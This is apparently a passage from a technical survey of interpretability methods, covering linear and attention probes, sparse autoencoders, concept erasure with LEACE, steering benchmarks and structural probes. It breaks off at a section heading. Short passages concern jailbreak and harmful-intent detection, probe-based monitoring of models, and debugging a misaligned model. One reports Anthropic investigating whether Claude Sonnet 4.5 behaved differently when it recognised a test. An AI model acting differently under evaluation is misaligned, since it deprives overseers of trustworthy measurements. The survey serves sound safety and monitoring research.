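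The researchers repeated the tests on Llama-3.1-8B in the standard setting and in every hard condition except shifted data, and the results were similar. They also compared eight autoencoder designs on a smaller Gemma model, and newer designs did not do significantly better.

When examples of a concept are rare, adding other training data may be an easier way to improve a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples. Using all the available negative examples, instead of only as many as there were positive ones, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam emails and 0.055 for dishonest answers. Adding positive examples written by a language model also helped when this only doubled or tripled the number of positive examples, but adding far more hurt performance.

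### Shifted data and suspect latents

For the shifted-data tests, Kantamneni and colleagues translated some inputs, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and used harder versions of two language tasks. They considered two explanations for the poor results with sparse codes. The probes might have used latents that only happened to correlate with the label, or the relevant latents might have failed on the new data.

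To test the first explanation, they took three tasks with poor results and kept eight latents for each. One language model described the latents, and another ranked them by how relevant the descriptions seemed. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on a task about the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment, but it did not help on the third task, about whether a historical figure was a politician. Both gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift.

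The "living room" task supports the second explanation. Its best latent detected an English phrase rather than the general concept of a living room. The latent had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 on French text. Across translations of the phrase into 15 languages, it was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

The descriptions also didn't always predict which latents would perform best. On the same task, the model ranked a latent for scientific experiments and laboratory equipment last, but that latent had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French data.

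### Finding faults in the data

Sparse codes may have the advantage that people can read the labels of the latents a probe uses. In one task, the probe had to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people. A single latent, active mainly on punctuation, reached an AUROC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

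Another latent revealed labeling errors in CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It activated on sentences such as "He will can go", which the dataset labels as grammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels.

An ordinary probe led to the same discovery in both cases. When applied to millions of tokens of other text, the ChatGPT probe responded most strongly to punctuation. Most of the labels that the CoLA probe contradicted with the highest confidence were wrong.

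The latent's one advantage was that it was more accurate than a logistic regression probe on sentences that CoLA had labeled wrongly, probably because it had almost no weights to fit to the errors. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on those with correct labels.

In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels add that the faults were much easier to find with existing tools for browsing latents. They also suspect their simpler method would miss a misleading property that was only the second or third most important to the probe.

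### Reading more than the last token

Some earlier studies had found an advantage for sparse codes. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage in detecting text about biological weapons. Their probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text (max-pooling), while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the final token's activations.

Max-pooling works well on sparse autoencoder latents because one strong activation can mean that a concept appears somewhere in the text. It works poorly on raw activations, whose individual coordinates usually have no such meaning. A fairer baseline is an attention probe, which learns two directions: one sets each token's weight, and the other scores each token for the concept. The probe's output is the weighted average of these scores.

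On a sample of the datasets, sparse codes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time when both used only the final token. This rose to 19.6% when the sparse codes were max-pooled across all tokens, but fell to 8.7% once the baselines included attention probes. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from comparing probes that read the whole text with probes that read one token.

This doesn't explain every disagreement between studies. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that studies also differ in how they select latents, which classifiers they use and which activations they read.

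### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They tried to detect harmful user requests to a Gemma 2 chat model, including those disguised with a jailbreak, a text meant to get around the model's safety training. They expected sparse codes to do best on new data because a probe with few latents should be less likely to rely on misleading correlations.

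The test data contained jailbreaks that the probes had not seen in training, and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking for a harmful instruction to be repeated in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on these data. The best single latent could not fit the training data well. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and similar test data, but it did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks and harmless requests.

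Smith and colleagues suspected that the autoencoders had learned too little about conversations because they were trained on ordinary text. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes fitted to the autoencoders' reconstructions also did worse on the new data than probes fitted to the original activations, so the autoencoders had lost some information about harmful intent.

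The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse codes. The researchers noticed from the latents that only their harmless training examples contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, and the correction probably also improved the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues decided to give research on improving sparse autoencoders lower priority, partly because of the harmful-intent test. Other groups had also found that simple methods did better than sparse autoencoders at probing, changing a model's output and removing dangerous knowledge, and most of the autoencoders' successes seemed narrow. The team expected sparse autoencoders to remain helpful for investigating puzzling behavior.

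Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, disagreed with this interpretation in a discussion of the post. He argued that even an autoencoder with perfect latents might not produce probes that generalize better, and that the experiment instead tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggests that the autoencoder did not find the right concepts. Both points seem reasonable. The result is good evidence against using these autoencoders to detect harmful intent, but weaker evidence about whether their latents match the model's features.

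### OpenAI's comparison with asking the model

A language model can often detect a concept when asked, without any probe. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared asking OpenAI's GPT-4o directly with using three kinds of probe on it. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive or negative movie reviews.

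One probe read the final token's activations. Another used max-pooled sparse codes with about 1,000 latents. The third, a prompted probe, also read the final token, but after the researchers added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to the text. They suspect the question makes the model gather the relevant information at that token.

Asking the model worked fairly well without labels, but with enough training data all three probes could do better, especially at detecting wrong answers. The prompted probe needed the fewest examples. Sparse codes did better than the ordinary probe on most tasks, but not on movie reviews, where the final token seems to hold most of the relevant information. Combining sparse codes with prompting added little.

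Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English text or on conversations, then tested them on other languages or on single passages. At the same score on data like the training data, probes on sparse codes did worse on the new data than the ordinary probe in two of four cases. The prompted probe did at least as well as the ordinary one in all four.

They recommend prompted probes when there is enough computing power to run the extra question, and sparse codes when there isn't but a trained autoencoder is already available. The second recommendation is less certain because they did not test attention probes, which removed much of the advantage of sparse codes in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. They also did not let the model reason before answering. A much smaller model trained to detect harmful content did about as well as their best methods on those tasks, or slightly better.

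### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that most of these negative results come from using sparse autoencoders for the wrong purpose. In a detection task, a probe can use labeled examples to search for the best direction, while an autoencoder has to learn a suitable one without information about the task. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because it provides a list of candidates. For example, researchers have used one to find which properties of headlines predict how many people click on them.

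Peng and colleagues explain the weaker detection results by noting that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. This is a good reason to expect some loss, but sparse codes won't necessarily do worse, because an encoder can make more of the information usable to a linear classifier.

In the running example, no linear probe on the activations can detect "exactly one of features 1 and 2 is active". With the true feature values, D's code is (1, 1, 0), and a linear classifier can separate A and B from C and D. With the one-step encoder, D's code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), halfway between the codes of A and B, so no linear classifier can separate D from A and B. Whether sparse codes help depends on how accurate they are, which fits the slightly better results that Barin-Pacela and colleagues got from codes optimized for each input.

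*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applied a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder to a model trained on neutrino detector data. The probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single autoencoder latent passed the paper's tests for this property. The autoencoder did separate two kinds of detector activity that principal component analysis, a simpler method that also needs no labels, combined into one component.

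The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are the best tool for discovery. Ordinary probes could also find the faults in the ChatGPT and CoLA datasets, which were unknown beforehand. A member of the DeepMind team noted that it was still unclear whether sparse autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's activations.

Marks describes a use between detection and discovery, for cases where a person knows which concept matters but has no data that isolate it. In earlier work, he and others had a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies but relied partly on gender. They removed this influence by reading the labels of the latents and switching off those related to gender, which required no examples labeled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier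 than it had seemed.

### A positive result with personal data

The clearest success for detection comes from an interpretability company's account of its own product work. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (Goodfire, 2025) describes finding names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. To protect customers, the developers trained their probes on artificial messages and used real ones only for testing.

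The probes classified every token using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the agent's main model. On real messages, probes on sparse autoencoder features found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations, including attention probes. Rakuten then deployed the sparse autoencoder probes.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why the result differs from those of earlier studies. The shift from artificial to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in those studies, and the autoencoder had fewer latents for its size, which may have reduced feature splitting. Many messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support, and sparse codes had no advantage in a separate test on English data alone. The task required a decision about each token, so differences in pooling cannot explain the result.

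A smaller language model trained specifically for the task found as many exact matches as the sparse codes and more partial ones. Goodfire argues that probes are more flexible, because a developer can add one for a new category without retraining the others. The probes also far outperformed prompting the same Llama model directly, with an F1 of 96% against 51%. This comparison supports using a model's activations, but it isn't specific evidence for sparse codes.

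### Why activation atlases have no comparable scores

An activation atlas can't be scored on these tests as it stands, because it produces a map for people to interpret and doesn't predict a label for each input.

A classifier built from an atlas could give each new input the most common label among the training inputs in the nearest cell. Its score would depend on the grid and on how UMAP had distorted the distances between vectors. The k-nearest neighbors baseline in the 113-dataset study avoids both problems by comparing inputs in the full activation space. A low score would also be little evidence that the atlas fails at its main purpose, suggesting ideas that people can test. The experiments with baseball and noodle patches are closer to a fair evaluation because they measured how often such ideas were right.

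### What laboratories use in practice

Linear and attention probes are usually the first choice for known concepts. They take little extra compute because they use activations that the model has already computed. Researchers at Google have adapted them for monitoring Gemini. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes detected harmful intent and expected them to be useful for monitoring other unsafe behavior.

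Laboratories use sparse autoencoders more to investigate behavior they can't yet explain. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, describes earlier work on a model that had become misaligned after additional training. The researchers compared its activations with the original model's and selected the latents that had changed most. This gave them a short list of possible causes without first having to guess the relevant concept.

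Google DeepMind's team has moved toward what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains that the team now judges its work by measurable progress on tasks related to AI safety. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognized a test. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Anthropic became suspicious because the model's rate of misaligned behavior in its existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero.

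Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 include early work on a sparse autoencoder that uses activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. Its researchers also use natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences instead of numbered latents. In a test reported on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, AI agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with these descriptions found the cause more often than agents using other methods, even without access to the data that had made the model misaligned.

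## Whether the model uses what each method finds

An accurate probe or a well-labeled latent shows that a layer carries information about a concept, but later layers may ignore that information. Suppose that in the running example the rest of the network uses only the first coordinate, so the output is y₁. B and C have the vectors (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). A probe on the second coordinate distinguishes them, yet the output is −0.5 for both. The activations alone don't show whether the network uses the second coordinate, so a researcher has to change that coordinate and check whether the output changes.

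A layer can carry unused information for ordinary reasons. Much of the input survives in the activations whether or not the network needs it, which is why Alain and Bengio's probes worked even on a network with random weights. A probe may also read a property that earlier layers have finished using.

### Removing a direction and adding one

Most experiments of this kind use one of two edits. For a direction u of length 1, they are

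removal: y′ = y − (u·y)u

addition: y′ = y + αu

where α sets the strength. The rest of the network then runs as usual on y′. Removal tests whether the model relies on the direction when it processes ordinary inputs. Addition, a common form of steering, tests whether the model responds to more of it, which it might do even if the direction plays little part in its normal behavior.

When feature directions overlap, removing one feature also affects others. In the running example, removing a1 sends both B and D to (0, 0.866), which removes the only difference between them, feature 1. It also changes B's vector, even though B never had feature 1. B's inner product with a2, which measures feature 2, falls from 1 to 0.75, so if the output for B gets worse, the cause is damage to feature 2.

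### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from the language model BERT's vectors to test which ones it needs to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property in the vectors, removed the directions it used, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT's final step could still predict words from the edited vectors.

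They added two controls. The first removed the same number of directions as the original edit, but chose them at random, because any large edit may lower accuracy. The second gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the final step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

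| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

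Probes found phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, but removing the information about these boundaries did not make the model's word prediction worse. Of the six properties tested, grammatical role had the lowest probe accuracy, but removing it had the largest effect on word prediction. Across all six, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero. Six properties are far too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase boundary result is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't imply that the model uses the property.

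This result applies only to the last layer, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. It also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the table. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did.

The figures for grammatical role are harder to interpret. BERT's layers have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Removing the same number of random directions did almost as much damage.

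### Linear erasure with less damage

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing a concept with a much smaller edit. It relies on a theorem that if every class has the same average vector, and only then, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. The theorem holds for cross-entropy and any other convex loss. With such a loss, a linear classifier does at least as badly on the real vectors as it would if each were replaced by its class average. If the averages are equal, the replaced vectors are all identical, so the classifier can only make a constant guess.

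For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula reduces to

y′ = y − δ · [w·(y − μ)] / (w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where δ is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the vectors. Of all linear edits (with an offset) that make the averages equal, this one changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance.

Applied to feature 1 in the running example, it gives

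- C: (0.24, −0.61)
- A: (0.19, −0.28)
- D: (0.06, 0.71)
- B: (0.01, 1.04)

A and D, which have feature 1, now have the same average as B and C, so logistic regression can only assign every input a probability of one half. But the four vectors lie on a line with A and D in the middle, so a nonlinear rule could still separate them from B and C. Even a linear cut-off at 0.9 on the second coordinate would classify three of the four correctly, which is possible because the guarantee covers average loss, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that AUROC can differ from chance when the averages are equal.

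An experiment on biographies shows another limit of the guarantee. Erasing gender from BERT's vectors lowered a profession classifier's accuracy only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between women and men in how often it recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the altered vectors raised it to 0.158. Women's and men's vectors can have equal averages over all biographies but not within each profession, so a classifier can still treat female and male surgeons differently.

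In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated three of the amnesic probing experiments with the smaller edit. Word prediction accuracy before the edit was again 94.1%.

| Edit | Grammatical role | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
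| Same number of random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Same number of random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. With LEACE, targeted removal did more damage for all three. BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but much less than the first experiments suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test for phrase boundaries, but the original edit for that property caused no loss, so excess damage can't explain the result.

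The method of removal also affects where a property seems to matter. *LEACE* erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time and found the largest effect at layer 11, while the older method gave the largest effect at layer 6. Linear probes for part of speech do best in layers earlier than 11, so the layer where a property is easiest to read need not be the one where removing it matters most.

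### Switching latents off

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers edit the code instead of projecting the activation vector. They set latent i to a chosen value α, decode the edited code, and add back the part of the original vector that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, this amounts to

y′ = y + (α − zᵢ)vᵢ.

Setting α to zero switches the latent off (ablation) and has no effect on inputs where the latent was already inactive. In the running example, switching off latent 1 leaves B unchanged, whereas removing the direction a1 altered it. The result for D depends on the code. With the correct code (1, 1, 0), D becomes B, as it should. With the one-step encoder's code (0.5, 0.5, 0), D becomes (0, 0.866), which still contains half of feature 1.

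*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used such edits to check whether latents that match a feature's direction also have the expected effect. The main tests used a small artificial network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. For each feature, Bal found the latent with the closest direction, ignoring its sign, and switched it off on inputs that contained only that feature.

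In a well-trained TopK autoencoder, all 22 features had a latent with an absolute cosine of at least 0.9. For two features, the matching latent was never active when the feature was present, even though the absolute cosine was above 0.999. In both cases, the network had stored two features in opposite directions, and one latent was the closest match for both. A latent's activation can't be negative, so it responded to one feature and never to the other. Forcing it to a negative value still raised the second feature's output, by 200 to 300 times as much as the other outputs on average. The latent could therefore steer the second feature but not detect it. A recovery measure that took the sign into account would have rejected both matches.

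According to the paper's abstract, up to 77% of latents are inactive for a poorly trained autoencoder. That percentage is calculated over all nearest matches, including those too weak to pass the threshold. In a later rerun, 3 of the 18 matches that passed the threshold were inactive.

Bal also tested one layer of GPT-2 Small with 83 concepts. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of the seven was never active on its concept. Switching off a matching latent typically affected the words for its own concept only about 1.6 times as much as those for other concepts. Seven latents are too few to establish a rate, but the check for inactive latents takes little compute and needs only the encoder.

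### Steering with probes and latents

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, ran an early benchmark of such interventions on four language models. They tried to make the models mention ten simple topics, such as yoga or coffee, in answers to open-ended prompts. Their probes detected every topic with 100% accuracy on test data, but steering the model with them required large edits. Steering with sparse autoencoders also required large edits, partly because of inaccurate latent labels. For example, a latent labeled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans. Asking the model to write about the topic gave the best combination of success and coherent text.

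Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a much larger comparison, with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from existing labels for sparse autoencoder latents. The methods that needed training data had 144 examples per concept. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero.

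| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

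The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering. Using labeled examples to choose latents made them much better at detection and slightly worse at steering. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detecting a concept usually differs from the best one for changing the output.

The running example suggests one reason. When C was replaced with an input that had no features, logistic regression found the direction (0.866, 0.5) for feature 1. This vector equals 1.155·a1 + 0.577·a2, so adding it to an activation strengthens both features, while adding the difference of means, a1, strengthens only feature 1.

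### Replies to AxBench

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels explain part of the sparse autoencoders' weak results. Two later papers pursued this by choosing latents differently.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that respond to certain words in the input from latents that promote certain words in the output. Few latents do both, and those that promote words are mostly in later layers. To find the latents that promote words, the researchers turned up one latent at a time while the model continued a neutral phrase ("In my experience,") and measured how much more likely the words associated with that latent's direction became.

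Keeping only latents that scored well on this test gave steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of the larger Gemma model, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. But Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 when they repeated the AxBench procedure without this filter, so filtering explains only part of the improvement. Their filtered scores also exclude concepts whose latents failed the test, while the scores for other methods cover all concepts.

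In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the latents' labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent got a tag if it was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely active elsewhere. The researchers also chose a steering strength for each latent by testing 20 answers at each strength. On several sites, steering with these latents came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but remained below prompting.

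The researchers also applied Arad and colleagues' output test, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. Better labels therefore seem to matter more than that test, at least for these topics. The topics were favorable, because each had at least 50 posts and the researchers kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags. Prompting also scored higher on these simpler labels than on the original ones.

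These replies show that AxBench underestimated what some latents can do, but not that a sparse autoencoder has a good steering latent for an arbitrary concept, which is closer to what AxBench measured. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behavior is not the best strategy, and suggests adding similar latents that may represent parts of the same concept. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for checking labels than for products.

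### Editing the input instead

Researchers test what an activation atlas suggests by changing the input, because the atlas doesn't supply a direction to add or remove. In one test, pasting a baseball onto an image of a grey whale made InceptionV1 classify it as a great white shark. Such a test shows that a visible change to the image affects the output of the whole network. The network produces all the resulting activations from an actual image, even if the image is odd.

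However, editing the input changes many features in many layers at once. The baseball adds red stitching, a round outline and a white surface, and the change in class doesn't show which of these mattered or where in the network. Editing activations can isolate one direction in one layer. It also works for properties such as part of speech, which can't be removed from a sentence without changing its words.

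A researcher could combine the two kinds of edit by pasting in the baseball and then removing the suspected stitching direction at one layer. If this changed the network's answer back to "grey whale", and removing random directions did not, that would be good evidence that the baseball affects the answer through the stitching direction.

### Limits of activation edits

Editing an activation vector may create one that the model never produces. Removing a1 sent both B and D to (0, 0.866), which is halfway between them and matches no input in the example. The network's response to such a vector may be weak evidence of how it processes real inputs.

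An experiment in *LEACE* shows signs of this problem. The experiment erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models and measured their prediction error in bits per byte of text. For the largest Pythia model, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, while random removal had almost no effect. Predicting each token only from its overall frequency gives a lower error, 2.66. Losing one kind of information shouldn't make a model worse than predicting without context, so the edit must also have disrupted other processing.

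The effect of steering also depends on its strength. In AxBench, stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions. In earlier layers, the answers expressed the concept better as strength increased, but only up to a point, after which they expressed it less well. In an example from Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, a "yoga" edit with a sparse autoencoder succeeded when the change was 0.9 times as long as the original activation vector. At 1.2 times, the model repeated a meaningless phrase. Steering that fails at one strength might therefore work at another, and steering that works only at an extreme strength is weak evidence about the model's normal behavior. If a concept lies along a curve, steering in a straight line can also move the activation off the curve at any strength.

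A successful edit doesn't show that the direction is one of the model's own features. Autoencoders with partly frozen random directions did about as well at causal editing as fully trained ones. If removing a concept has no effect, the model may still use the concept, because LEACE leaves nonlinear information in place and a later layer may recover the concept from the unedited vectors of other tokens.

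## Similarity between inputs derived from probes, atlases and sparse codes

Researchers can calculate how similar two inputs are by comparing their probe scores, their positions on an activation atlas or their sparse codes. Each measure leaves out some differences, so two inputs can be identical by one measure and unrelated by another. In the formulas below, h and h′ are the activation vectors of two inputs at the same layer, and z and z′ are their sparse codes.

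### Distances from probe scores

For one probe with weights w, the distance between two inputs is the difference between their scores:

|w·h − w·h′| = |w·(h − h′)|.

The distance between two inputs under a linear probe is the absolute difference between their probe scores, so the probe's offset cancels. The distance also does not include any difference between their activations that is perpendicular to the probe's weight vector w. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, it therefore measures difference along only one dimension.

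In the running example, the logistic regression probe for feature 1 scores both B and C at −0.5, so the distance between them is 0, even though B has feature 2 and C has feature 3. This is reasonable if only feature 1 matters, since neither input has it. The difference-of-means probe is equally accurate but scores them −0.25 and −1, a distance of 0.75, so the choice between equally accurate probes can change which inputs count as similar.

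To combine several probes, a researcher puts their weights in the rows of a matrix W and calculates

‖W(h − h′)‖ = √((w₁·(h − h′))² + (w₂·(h − h′))² + …).

This distance leaves out any difference between h and h′ that changes none of the probe scores. It also depends on how the probes are scaled. Doubling a probe's weights and offset doesn't change its classifications, but it doubles the probe's contribution to W(h − h′). Dividing each score by its standard deviation over a sample removes this dependence. If some probes are for related concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", the distance will still count much of the same difference twice.

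Adding probes doesn't remove interference. If the rows of W are the three feature directions a1, a2 and a3, every distance is 1.22 times the Euclidean distance between the activation vectors, so C and D are still the farthest apart. A set of linear probes can stretch, shrink or drop directions of activation space, but it can't separate features that overlap there.

### The structural probe

Researchers can also learn the whole matrix from examples of the distances they want, instead of combining separate probes. Hewitt and Manning (2019) did this for grammar in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. A sentence's syntax tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the words "store" and "was" are next to each other in the text but four links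 apart in the tree, while "chef" and "was" are one link apart.

The structural probe predicts this distance from the activation vectors of words i and j:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Training adjusts B to minimize the absolute difference between predicted and true distances, averaged over all pairs of words in each sentence. The same B is used for every sentence. Hewitt and Manning also trained a second matrix to make the squared length of each word's transformed vector match the word's depth in the tree.

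They used squared distance because it worked better, but left open why it did. One possible reason is that squared distances can fit any tree exactly. If each link has its own perpendicular direction and a length of 1, the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them, by Pythagoras' theorem. Ordinary distances can't do this for a word with three dependents. Each dependent would have to be 1 away from the word and 2 away from the other dependents, so every pair of dependents would have to lie on opposite sides of the word, which is impossible with three.

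Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on newspaper sentences with known parse trees. For each sentence, they built the tree that connected all the words with the smallest total predicted distance, then counted how many of its links matched the known tree. They also measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Source of the distances | Correct links | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
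| Every word linked to the next one | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same vectors after a random, untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The untrained layer is the most useful baseline because it mixes information between words without having learned anything about language. The trained models got 17 to 23 percentage points more of the links right. The distances also needed only a small part of the activation space, since mapping the 768- or 1,024-dimensional vectors to more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the trees.

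### Doubts about the structural probe

The result depends on what the researcher trains the distance to do. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) kept the structural probe's distance formula but trained it as a parser, which only has to produce the right tree. On a multilingual version of BERT, the parser found more correct links than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, leading by 11.1 percentage points in English, but the structural probe's distances had the higher rank correlation in all nine.

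Both results make sense because the parser only needs to tell near words from far ones, while the structural probe has to rank all the distances. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer counting correct links, an established measure, but the rank correlation is more relevant to a similarity structure because it covers every pair of words.

The learned distance reflects meaning as well as grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested trained probes on sentences in which they had replaced many words with invented ones, leaving the grammar unchanged. They compared the structural probe with a baseline that predicts a typical tree for each sentence length. BERT's lead over this baseline in rank correlation fell from 0.078 on normal sentences to 0.037 on the altered ones, and the lead of RoBERTa, a related model, fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2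 did slightly worse than a baseline that links each word to the next.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack grammatical knowledge. The probes learned from normal sentences, where meaning helps predict grammar, so the drop may be a weakness of the probes. The drop does show that two words can be close under this distance partly because words with such meanings usually go together.

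Later studies found other weaknesses. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy falls when related words are farther apart in the sentence or deeper in the tree, and that a distracting word next to the main verb can cause errors. One likely cause is that most links in the training data connect adjacent words. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) also finds that probes perform worse over long distances and on grammatical relations whose head words vary more.

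*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes that a structural probe's distances were designed to represent whether two words are syntactically related, but not the type or direction of the relation. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns are one link from the verb, so even a perfect probe's distances wouldn't show which is the subject.

### Neighbors, maps and class attributions

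An activation atlas offers three ways to compare two activation vectors:

- Neighbor overlap is |N(h) ∩ N(h′)| / |N(h) ∪ N(h′)|, where N(h) is the set of the k sample vectors closest to h in the full activation space.
- Map distance is ‖p − p′‖, where p and p′ are the positions of the two vectors on the two-dimensional map.
- Attribution distance is ‖a − a′‖, where a lists the vector's attribution to each class, h · ∇ₕ logit_c.

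Neighbor overlap doesn't measure how far away the neighbors are. In the running example, C's nearest neighbors are A and B, although C shares no features with either. Every vector has k nearest neighbors, even one that resembles nothing else in the sample, so the distances are worth checking too.

Attribution distance leaves out differences that don't affect the estimated contributions to the classes. In InceptionV1's last layer before the class scores, the gradient for each class is the same for every input, so the attribution distance equals ‖W(h − h′)‖, where the rows of W are the network's own class weights. This is a distance computed with several probes, except that the weights come from training the network rather than from fitting probes. In earlier layers the gradient varies between inputs, so no single W gives the distance.

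This measure helps find inputs that have similar effects on a classifier's output. A window on a fireboat and a window on a streetcar could have similar attributions even if their activation vectors differ. But two textures that the network represents quite differently would also seem similar if neither supported any class.

Distance on the atlas map is the weakest of the three measures of similarity. UMAP calculates the map from the activation vectors, so the map adds no evidence of similarity and can distort the distances between them. The map is more useful for choosing which pairs of inputs to compare in the full activation space.

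An atlas usually contains one random patch per image, so all three measures compare patches. Two photographs of the same dog could seem unrelated if the atlas used the dog's face from one and the grass from the other.

### Cosine and overlap between sparse codes

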